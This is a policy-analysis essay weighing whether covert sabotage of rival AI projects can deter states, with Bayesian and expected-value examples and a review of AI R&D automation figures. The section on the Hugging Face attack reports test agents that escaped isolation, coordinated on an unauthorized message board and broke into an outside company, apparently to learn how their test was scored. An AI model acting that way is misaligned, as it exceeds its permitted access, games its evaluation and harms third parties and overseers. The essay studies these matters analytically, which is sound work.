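If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, sabotage deters only when q, the chance that it succeeds, is above 99 percent. The threshold is 90 percent for a prize worth ten times the cost and 50 percent for one worth twice the cost. Leaders who think the prize is a strategic monopoly will assume the higher ratios. Judging by the precedents, covert sabotage is unlikely to have a 99 percent chance of success.

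Deterrence is even harder once a project is under way, because C should include only the money that the state hasn't yet spent. A government that has already used three quarters of its budget stands to win 400 times what it has left to spend, which raises the threshold to 99.75 percent. Denial therefore deters most before a project begins, but the proposal's main red line, a recursion, comes near the end.

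Fear of a rival also raises the probability of successful sabotage, q, needed to deter a state. Suppose the state expects a loss L if its rival wins. Winning then brings V and avoids L, so the state races when (1 − q)(V + L) > C, where C is the cost of racing. If V and L are each 100 times C, q has to exceed 99.5 percent to deter it. This motive disappears if the state believes its rival will hold back too. The threat therefore works better when it restrains both sides, as the proposal intends, than when one state uses it against another while still racing.

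The inequality assumes that successful sabotage destroys the whole prize. If sabotage only delays the project and the delay removes a fraction d of the prize, the state races when (1 − qd)V > C. If the prize is worth 100 times the cost, and sabotage always succeeds (q = 1) but removes only half of the prize's value (d = 0.5), the state can still expect to win 50 times what it spends. Delay denies the state the prize only when d is close to 1, for example because the rival finishes first and takes everything.

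Abecassis accepts that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a cautious government, even if the expected value favored racing. But he also warns that fear or ambition could make leaders more willing to gamble than usual. A government that expected to lose control of the system would see V as negative and have no reason to race. Deterrence by denial is needed for governments that don't expect to lose control, and these are also the ones with the highest V.

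Abecassis concludes that a strong enough threat would probably have to include punishment. If a state is sure that racing will also bring a punishment P, it races only when (1 − q)V > C + P. If the prize V is worth 100 times the project's cost C and sabotage succeeds half the time (q = 0.5), the punishment would have to exceed 49 times the project's cost. Covert sabotage seems unlikely to inflict that much.

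### Replies from the proposal's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A rival determined to race whatever happens may still choose a safer, slower path if other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. It would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research.

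The first of these benefits seems realistic, because a rival would lose much less by switching methods than by giving up. The second is less clearly a benefit, because hardening raises C, which discourages racing, but also lowers q, which encourages it. If the prize is worth 100 times the original cost and sabotage has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding, racing isn't worthwhile, since the state can expect to win only half of what it spends. If hardening then triples the cost and reduces the chance of successful sabotage to 90 percent, the state can expect to win ten times the original cost while spending three times that cost, so it races. Hardening is also what Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to do. The expense might slow a rival for a while, but the rival would end up with a project that was much harder to sabotage.

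Delaney also mentions that China might plant hidden malicious behavior in an American model, or just claim to have done so, which could make it hard for the United States to trust its own systems for sensitive work. This distrust would matter most in military uses, which are the ones that could bring dominance. In the inequality, it reduces V but does not change q.

Suspicion of sabotage could also outlast the attack. If engineers can't be sure that a checkpoint is clean, restoring it doesn't settle the matter, and the investigation has no obvious end. Even a false claim of sabotage could lead the developer to spend ten days checking. This lasting doubt may be the best reply to the argument that sabotage only delays, because a state can retrain a model much faster than it can regain confidence in one. But nobody has shown that a government would hold back a powerful system over such a suspicion,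 least of all a government that believed it was about to lose a race. If a saboteur bluffed too often, the developer would also learn to ignore the claims. And for the developer to suspect sabotage at all, the saboteur or somebody else must reveal part of the secret.

### Security and datacenters in late 2026

Any guess at q depends on how easily a saboteur can get in and how much there is to damage in one place. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", and Delaney described computing power as very centralized.

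The known insider cases fit the first description. Tian could log in to a colleague's machine, and the Beijing engineer's old account still worked and had the highest level of privileges after his department was supposed to have given up access. Prosecutors say that Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account over a year. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that a judge has since sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge also found that the evidence didn't establish that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period.

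These cases date from 2022 to 2024, however, so they support what Hendrycks and Khoja wrote about 2025 better than they support a claim about late 2026. Companies may have tightened their security since then, which is hard for outsiders to check. The risk from insiders is the part of the premise most likely to still hold. All three men were employees or interns with legitimate access to at least some of their company's systems, and a developer can't train a large model without giving many people that kind of access. But copying files is easier than secretly altering a training run, so Ding's success doesn't show that he could have sabotaged anything.

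Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, but the buildings are near each other and share one fast network. A training run on such a cluster is therefore a large target in one location, as the proposal assumes. However, these runs are becoming less fragile. In Meta's design, each building can hold complete copies of the model that train on different data, and if one copy fails, the others continue. An attacker who disabled a single building might slow the run without stopping it.

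*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) goes further and proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, partly so that attacks don't interrupt its progress. Mueller is one of the three RAND researchers who doubted that the threat of sabotage would make a state halt. If the United States took this advice, q would fall, and covert sabotage would be the first rung to lose its value.

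## Whether a hidden attack can carry a threat

For a hidden attack to deter a rival as well as delay it, the rival must learn something from it. A government can give way to a threat only if it knows what the other side wants it to stop doing. It must also believe that the other side has the ability to damage its project and the resolve to do so, that is, a willingness to accept the losses and risks. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability times will times the opponent's belief in both. If any of these is zero, the product is zero, so an ability the opponent doesn't believe in won't deter it.

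The victim of a hidden attack may think that something broke, that an unknown enemy attacked it, or that a particular government did, depending on how much stays hidden.

### When the victim sees only a fault

A developer that blames a bug learns nothing about a rival's demands, ability or resolve.

Real engineers would rarely be so sure. They would start with a small suspicion of sabotage and revise it after each failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of each revision. The numbers below are only illustrative.

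Suppose engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that somebody is sabotaging their training run. Without sabotage, 20 percent of runs fail, and with it, 60 percent do. If the run fails, the chance that somebody sabotaged it becomes

(0.01 × 0.6) ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. Failure is three times as likely with sabotage, but unsabotaged runs are so much more common that they still account for nearly all failures. The saboteur has ruined the run, and the engineers are still 97 percent sure that nobody attacked them.

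Suppose that every failure the saboteur causes leaves a trace, such as an altered file, and that only 0.1 percent of unsabotaged runs fail and leave the same trace by accident. Replacing 0.2 with 0.001 raises the engineers' belief in sabotage to about 86 percent. They would then treat the failure as an attack, and any evidence strong enough to warn them would also prompt them to search for the intruder. The operation would no longer be clandestine, though it might still be covert.

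An attacker might hope to communicate the threat gradually by repeating attacks that leave no trace. Each failure triples the engineers' estimate of the odds of sabotage, so five in a row would raise their belief to about 71 percent. But this holds only if the failures are independent. A flaw in the developer's own method could ruin all five runs, and most engineers would look for that first.

A public threat has a much larger effect. If a rival has announced that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion, engineers who start one might put the chance of sabotage at 30 percent before anything goes wrong. A single failure without a trace would then raise it to about 56 percent. An accident would make them just as suspicious, so ordinary faults would have some deterrent effect, but the rival would also be blamed for them. The engineers would still know what the rival objects to only from the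 announcement.

### When the victim sees sabotage but no attacker

If engineers find hostile code in a training system, they have evidence that an enemy can get in, though perhaps only by one route, which the developer will now close. The code is weaker evidence of the enemy's resolve, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous risks little.

The developer also has to guess what the attacker is demanding. The attacker might object to an intelligence recursion, a contract with the armed forces or the developer's lead over everyone else. It also might not be a government. ByteDance, for example, alleged that its former intern acted out of a workplace grievance.

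Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) argue in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* that hackers almost always have to prepare in secret, because a victim with advance warning would fix the weakness they mean to use, but that admitting responsibility afterwards is a political choice. Poznansky and Perkoski expect attackers to stay silent when they can succeed without the victim's cooperation, as in espionage or damage to infrastructure, and expect more attackers to claim credit when the aim is to make the victim change its behavior.

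A victim who reasons the same way will take silence as a sign that the attacker only wanted delay. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski says Russia had little to gain from claiming credit for its alleged interference in the 2016 American presidential election, because it wanted to influence events rather than win attention for a cause. Doubt about who was responsible also made it harder for the United States to take a firm stance. Such doubt protects a state that only wants to slow a rival's AI project, but hinders one that wants the rival to stop.

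Blackmail is an exception. Hackers who called themselves the Guardians of Peace stole data from Sony and demanded that the company not release *The Interview*, a film about assassinating North Korea's leader. Many people suspected North Korea, which denied involvement. Poznansky and Perkoski judge that the demand still partly succeeded, at least in part because Sony knew that the hackers had its emails and financial records. Sony needed a clear demand and proof that the people making it had carried out the attack, but it didn't need them to name a government.

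A state could try something similar against an AI developer by having a front group threaten to publish stolen model weights. But publishing a dangerous model would make it available to terrorists, which the proposal's nonproliferation measures are meant to prevent. Perkoski also distinguishes such blackmail from a state's attempt to make an opponent abandon a nuclear weapons program. MAIM's demands are closer to the nuclear case. Sony had to decide about one film, whereas a government that gives up a recursion must continue to refrain from it and trust the other side to leave the government alone in return.

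Victims can also guess the attacker from the circumstances. *Cover Stories* (2024) argues that foreign and domestic audiences use circumstantial as well as direct evidence to judge whether a state was behind a covert action. Few states have both the skill and the motive to sabotage a leading AI project, so an American developer would probably suspect China before anyone had forensic proof. But it would suspect China whether or not China had done it, so its suspicion would be weak evidence of Chinese resolve. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If so, Russia could sabotage the project and let China take the blame.

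### When the victim can name the attacker

A victim that knows who attacked it can compare the attack with what that government has said and done before, even if the attacker never confesses publicly. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that rival governments tend to see and draw conclusions from each other's covert operations, even when the public doesn't see them. Using declassified documents on Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, they found that both adversaries and local partners treated secret military aid as credible evidence of resolve.

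They give three reasons why such aid was convincing: the state couldn't recover what it had spent, it risked escalation by the other side, and its leaders risked political trouble at home. These reasons also apply to some degree to a state that sabotages a training run, which may lose access that took years to build and may face retaliation or embarrassment. But covert aid to a war continues for a long time and the adversary can watch it grow, while a single spoiled run gives a rival much less evidence.

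Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist who studies covert regime change, finds the argument persuasive overall, but in *Article Review 76* (O'Rourke 2017) she asks why an adversary shouldn't take secrecy as a sign of weakness. Covert operations carry costs and risks, but usually fewer than open ones. She counts 66 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In most of the interventions, she writes, American leaders avoided open invasion because the stakes were too low to justify one. An adversary that knew this would have been right to see the secrecy as a sign of limited American commitment.

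According to O'Rourke, Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that an adversary will discount the open option when it can see that leaders are unable to use it. The adversary then compares covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing, so covert action looks resolute. This is awkward for MAIM, because its escalation ladder continues to open cyberattacks and missile strikes. If the rival believes those are out of the question, covert sabotage may look bold, but threats to escalate further look empty. If it believes they are available, it may wonder why the attacker chose something milder.

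O'Rourke raises the related problem that covert interventions in the case studies often seem to have communicated mainly a willingness to intervene covertly. For the proposal to work, the rival must also infer that open attacks will follow. Explaining the ladder in advance would help the rival recognize sabotage as an early step rather than the most the attacker dared to do. But that explanation has to be given in words, which the rival still has to believe.

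Naming the attacker privately also doesn't oblige anyone to do it publicly. Winter-Levy (2019), reviewing Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, describes memos from 1951 and 1952 in which American intelligence concluded that the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union were fighting an undeclared air war over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. Both superpowers kept the air war secret. Poznansky and Perkoski think such shared silence can also help a threat succeed, because a government can give in without facing public pressure to retaliate.

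A denial may reduce the danger of retaliation even if few people believe it. *Denying the Obvious* compares reactions to open attacks with reactions to attacks that are covert in name only, and finds that denials have a significant effect. An earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon found no such effect, so the evidence is mixed. If the newer result holds, a state could let its rival's leaders know who sabotaged them and still make retaliation less likely by publicly denying it.

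Something like this may have happened at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, when Chinese officials linked years of intrusions into computer networks at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. Security researchers call the campaign Volt Typhoon. *The Wall Street Journal* disclosed the meeting in April 2025, citing people familiar with it. According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the remarks startled American officials, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame the campaign on criminals.

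Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", although most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The hackers hadn't disrupted anything, and Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) describes them as positioning themselves for later hostilities.

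Washington already knew from the intrusions that the hackers could get in, and in Geneva it heard who was responsible and what they objected to. SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China* says that American officials understood the intrusions as an attempt to deter support for Taiwan. So a state can privately turn a covert operation into a threat, but in this case the threat depended on a conversation that came after years of intrusions. A recursion might last only months, which would leave a rival much less time to work out what an attack means.

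Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a private threat of this kind works. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that if a government changes course after such a threat, observers can't tell whether it was coerced or chose freely. The same would be true if a state quietly abandoned a recursion.

A state can instead disclose its operations publicly. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American disclosures of operations against Iran and Russia. Officials also told reporters about efforts to develop information warfare tactics aimed at Russia's leaders and elites, to deter interference in the 2020 elections. The article calls such declarations "tying-hands signals" because an administration that backs away from them loses credibility at home and abroad. If a state publicly claimed an act of sabotage against an AI project, the victim would know who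 was making the threat, and its citizens would know whom to be angry with.

### Why proving a cyber capability often destroys it

A government would find it difficult to avoid these problems by showing its rival what covert sabotage it could carry out, without doing it, because a hidden way into a computer system may stop working once the rival learns about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch through cyber and electronic warfare. If the North Koreans understood which weaknesses the Americans were using, they could fix them.

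Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine that guarantees retaliation deters nobody because the Soviets haven't announced it. They could have announced the machine without weakening it, but a saboteur's weapon depends partly on secrecy. If the saboteur says nothing, the rival has no reason to worry. If it claims to have access but offers no proof, the rival may not believe it, and Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might mistake even a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff. If it proves that it has access, the rival can block that access.

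The same thing happened with submarines. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter if they found out. A spy ring eventually revealed the capability, and the Americans needed years to recover part of it.

War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* lists the same difficulty among the reasons cyberattacks are poor tools of coercion. A state that signals an attack beforehand endangers its access to the target. The article adds that coercion also routinely fails with other tools, including sanctions and bombing. A threat to sabotage AI projects could therefore be unreliable without being much worse than the alternatives.

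Green and Long suggest that a state should keep a capability secret if it is hard to replace and easy for the enemy to counter, but can reveal one that it could replace and that the enemy would be slow to counter. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans were listening, but they had other sources, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet air defense forces.

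By these tests, a state should usually conceal its means of covert sabotage, because developers can quickly repair a software weakness once they know about it and remove an insider once they identify one. A state gives away less by saying that it could attack a datacenter's power or cooling, since everybody knows that a datacenter needs both, and new supplies take a long time to build. But under the proposal, these are targets for overt attack. The capabilities a state can most safely advertise are thus mostly on the overt rungs of the escalation ladder, and covert sabotage would have to depend on them for its deterrent effect.

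Partial disclosure might ease the problem. Holmes argues that a state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while misleading them about the details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. A saboteur might likewise describe an effect in a rival's datacenter without explaining its cause. But the rival could search its own machines for the cause, which Soviet engineers could not do with a foreign aircraft.

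Taking credit for an old attack may be a better option. Poznansky and Perkoski argue that doing so can make a state's threats of future attacks more believable. If the rival has already closed the way in, the attacker loses little by revealing it. The rival learns what the attacker was once able to do, though it can still hope that its new defenses are better.

The case for revealing a secret capability is stronger early, before governments have committed themselves to a project. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) considers long peacetime competition rather than crises, and finds that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and the adversary may struggle to respond. A long competition also gives a state time to develop a replacement for whatever it reveals. Once a rival has started a recursion, there may be no time for that, and the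 attacker will want to save any access it has for the attack itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Even if a victim identifies an intruder, the intruder may not be a government with a demand. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

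METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was probably to understand how the test scored them. No state had sent them, and they had no demands for Hugging Face.

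Attribution took only four days after disclosure, but OpenAI was unusually well placed to provide it because the agents were its own. A foreign company might not look as hard or admit what it found. Suppose agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American one during a badly run test. Investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to China but wrongly conclude that the Chinese government had ordered it. Before retaliating or looking for a demand behind the intrusion, the American government would need to know whether anyone had meant to attack.

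The possibility of runaway agents also weakens the evidence in the Bayesian example, where a telltale trace raised belief in sabotage to 86 percent. Suppose that figure refers to sabotage by a state, and that there is also a 1 percent chance that stray agents are interfering with the run, with the same effects and the same trace. The trace then raises belief that a state is responsible to only about 46 percent. The figures are again illustrative, but they show how a second plausible culprit can leave the victim sure that something interfered with the run but unsure whether a state was behind it.

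After July 2026, a government whose hackers are caught inside a rival's training system can say that an AI agent escaped from a test, and the excuse is no longer absurd. It may help the government avoid retaliation, but it also makes the attack less useful as a warning, because the victim has more reason to doubt that the attack was meant as one.

### Deterrence without a named attacker

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because of attribution, which MAIM lacks. A country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike in return. They argue that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, and that AI systems might even become the attackers themselves, with no clear operator to punish. The Hugging Face attack partly supports the second possibility. The agents attacked without orders, but they had an operator, and the operator identified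 them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. In their account, a state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, rather than in response to an attack. The state already knows whose project it is, so it has no one to identify before acting. They also argue that the expectation of sabotage can deter even if no culprit is named.

The expectation of failure can deter a state even when the saboteur is hidden. The inequality for deterrence by denial depends on the chance that sabotage succeeds, not on who carries it out. *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2023) lends this argument some support. It argues that frameworks drawn from nuclear strategy and punishment fit cyberspace poorly, and makes the case for denial instead.

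Weak attribution can even help the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney also object that fear of escalation could deter a state from attacking an AI project, but an attacker has less to fear if it is harder to identify. Their doubts about attribution therefore partly undercut this objection. The victim might still retaliate against the wrong country, which would leave others worse off, though perhaps not the saboteur.

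But Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to steer rivals toward safer methods, which takes more than an expectation of failure. Suppose a recursion offers a state a prize worth 100, slower research offers one worth 60, and both require the same small effort. If the state expects unknown saboteurs to ruin half of all advanced AI projects, a recursion is worth 50 on average and slower research 30, so it still prefers the recursion. If it knows that saboteurs will attack only recursions, a recursion is still worth 50 but slower research keeps its full value of 60, so the state prefers slower research. The attacks on a recursion are equally effective in both cases, but the state knows how to avoid them only in the second.

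Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early escalations can serve as the message if other communication fails. For this to work, the victim has to notice the attack and connect it with what it was doing at the time. A pattern could help the victim make that connection. If a developer's systems failed whenever it handed research over to AI and ran normally whenever it stopped, the developer might work out the rule without knowing who was enforcing it.

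Animals learn to avoid an electric fence by touching it more than once and feeling the shock immediately. Covert sabotage of a training run may take weeks to show its effects, and an AI recursion has no obvious starting date. The developer could also be doing several things that a rival might object to, so it may not know which one prompted the attack. An attack visible and prompt enough to teach the developer what to avoid would no longer be covert in the proposal's sense, even if its sponsor stayed anonymous.

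A specific demand also implies a promise that the government threatening to sabotage a recursion will leave its rival alone if the rival stops. An unknown attacker can't make that promise, because the victim can't judge whether the attacker will keep its word and has nobody to complain to if it doesn't. A front group could state the demand, but it couldn't commit a government to anything. The government making the threat therefore has to identify itself to the rival's leaders, perhaps through a private diplomatic channel, and convince them that it speaks for everyone able to attack them. If both China and Russia can sabotage an American project, a promise from China alone doesn't make the project safe, even if it slows down.

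## What the saboteur can know before and after acting

Before attacking a rival's AI project, a government needs to know whether the rival has crossed a red line, and afterwards it needs to know whether the attack worked. If it has promised to leave the rival alone if the rival stops, it must also be able to tell whether the rival has stopped. These questions require different evidence. A spy may know that a recursion is under way without knowing whether last month's tampering slowed it, and a saboteur may do the intended damage to a project that was never dangerous.

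### Seeing a rival's progress from outside

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends on the United States and China observing each other's AI development, and that both are prone to fail at it. The proposal emphasizes computing power, chips and datacenters. Arnold considers these unreliable proxies for progress, because new algorithms, model architectures or ways of learning from less data could matter as much and can't be seen in satellite photographs.

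His example is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and partly credited its algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. An analyst who had counted China's chips correctly could still have underestimated the model. But DeepSeek revealed what R1 could do by publishing it, and a government seeking a strategic monopoly wouldn't publish anything.

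Hendrycks and colleagues can point to the close correlation between computing power and benchmark scores, but it holds on average across many models, and a single project can beat the trend. The correlation also doesn't show what a datacenter is doing, since the same chips could answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated research in the afternoon.

The work is also spread over many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, besides European ones such as Mistral in France, and some have numerous worksites. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and China's government can watch people at home with far fewer restrictions. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps the Americans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes sufficient visibility on each side a condition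 of stability, so poor visibility on one side is a problem even if the other sees well.

Arnold's last objection is that spying on a rival's progress can also mean stealing its research, since an agent who copies research notes to gauge that progress then has the notes. The rival can't tell monitoring from theft and has good reason to block both. It may also spread false information that understates its progress to avoid being sabotaged.

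Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could push states toward early or miscalculated escalation. They blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, because the danger would exist even without their proposal. They are probably right about the cause, but a state that adopts MAIM still has to choose its targets with whatever visibility it has.

### Gradual progress past a vague line

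Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion to exclude the AI-assisted research that companies already do. Abecassis of MIRI objects that a rival could approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem. The objection was mostly theoretical in 2025, but in 2026 two leading American developers began to publish measures of how much of their research AI was doing.

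Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced its R&D Automation Index in September. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90 percent, with no work at AL5.

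On a strict reading, then, Anthropic hadn't begun to cross the line. But Hendrycks's example of the line, which Abecassis quotes, is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so only human supervision separated it from that example. A company could keep human supervisors in name long after they had stopped influencing the research, and a spy would have to judge how much they still contributed.

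According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it compiled from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted into a hierarchy with 378 kinds of task at the lowest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. An intelligence agency that stole the same records could also have a model grade them, which supports Hendrycks's view that a rival could detect a recursion. The records would also give the agency a detailed account of how Anthropic does research.

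OpenAI used other measures in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

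Neither set of figures directly shows how much faster AI is improving. METR investigated that question at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure for one company could thus be 0 percent, 26 percent, twofold or twelvefold within a few months, and a government would have to decide which of these its red line refers to.

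A line at full automation might also come too late. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But a line at some degree of speedup would be harder to observe. Markus Brinsa, a consultant, reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. He adds that in the private version the company acknowledged it might plausibly have passed that mark. If a rival had drawn its line at a doubling, even an honest insider couldn't have told it whether Anthropic had crossed that line.

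Outsiders know much less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for public signs of acceleration, such as benchmark results and company revenues, and found that several had other possible explanations. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is visible only if you count the companies' unreleased models.

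Anthropic did show METR such models, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. His reasoning matches Arnold's point about spying, that the facts a rival would need to judge whether to worry would also help it catch up.

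### Three false alarms in four

Suppose an intelligence agency reviews a rival's AI work at regular intervals, and 2 percent of the periods it reviews contain a recursion. Its warning sign, perhaps a sudden jump in the chips assigned to internal research, appears in 80 percent of those periods and in 5 percent of the rest. The numbers are only illustrative. Over 1,000 periods, the agency would see this:

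| | Recursion | No recursion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No warning sign | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About three in four of the alarms (49 of 65) are false because, although the sign is 16 times as likely during a recursion, periods without one are 49 times as common. The agency also misses four of the 20 recursions. In Arnold's examples of these two errors, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a surge toward superintelligence, or it might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new architecture.

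The agency could wait for a second sign. If the second sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it, 84 percent of the alarms supported by both are real. But the agency then misses about seven recursions instead of four, and a recursion may be moving fast while it waits. Two signs are also rarely independent. A large order of chips and a new power line could both come from the same ordinary expansion.

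The result depends heavily on the 2 percent figure, which nobody can measure because nobody is known to have run a recursion yet. If analysts instead assume that 20 percent of periods contain one, they will conclude that four alarms in five are real. Two agencies with the same facts about a rival could therefore disagree about whether to attack. An agency that grows more fearful will find its alarms more convincing, even if it has learned nothing new.

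### Why a cheap attack needs less evidence

How sure a state needs to be depends on what the attack costs it. Let p be the chance that the rival is really running a recursion, q the chance that the attack succeeds, B the benefit of stopping a real recursion, and K the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking pays on average when

p > K ÷ (qB)

If B is 100 and an open strike brings a loss of 60 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, the state should be at least 67 percent sure that the project has crossed a line before it strikes. If covert sabotage brings a loss of 5 and succeeds half the time, 10 percent is enough. A single alarm in the example makes the state about 25 percent sure, which justifies sabotage but not an open strike. If a government sabotaged a project after every such alarm, about three quarters of its targets would have crossed no line.

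Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that hidden attacks do little diplomatic damage, but this also makes it reasonable to attack on poor evidence. Their warning that leaders with only missiles might use them holds if the leaders are frightened enough. If B were 1,000 instead of 100, an open strike would be worthwhile at a probability of about 7 percent, so one alarm would justify it. Covert sabotage does less harm than an open strike but more than inaction, and it will mostly replace inaction while alarms are common and leaders are only moderately worried.

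Despite these mistakes, the rival still has an incentive to hold back. In the example, a state that never runs a recursion sets off the alarm in 5 percent of periods, and one that runs a recursion sets it off in 80 percent, so restraint cuts the risk of attack by a factor of 16. But if each period is a month, even a restrained state has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and it may begin to doubt that restraint is worthwhile.

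Secrecy also keeps the attacker from learning that it chose the wrong target. If a missile hit a datacenter that only served customers, the victim would protest and invite journalists to the ruins. If the attack on the same datacenter were hidden, the victim would blame a bug, and the attacker would go on trusting the evidence that misled it.

### Why covert damage is hard to measure

Damage assessment is the attacker's judgement of whether an attack worked and how much delay it caused. After a missile strike, a satellite can show whether the building is still standing, though not how many chips survived. Covert sabotage may leave no damage for a satellite to photograph. To judge its effect, the attacker would need to compare the developer's model with the one it would have had without the sabotage, which nobody can observe. Abecassis notes that even developers haven't been able to predict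 how good their next model will be at a given skill. This unpredictability keeps the saboteur from measuring the effect of the sabotage, just as it keeps the victim from noticing it.

A victim that notices the sabotage can make the damage harder to assess. A company that has lost a month of training may keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, or release an older model on schedule. It could also fake damage. If its engineers find the intruder, they can leave its access open and let it see records of failing runs while the real work continues elsewhere. Arnold expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage, and a state that has just been attacked can use the attack to explain a lack of progress.

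The developer may also move the work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so the total barely changed. If a saboteur had caused the restriction, an agent who watched only Astra would have overestimated the setback, because experiments on other models still have some value. An agent who watched only total electricity use would have missed the setback, because those experiments don't necessarily replace work on the most capable model.

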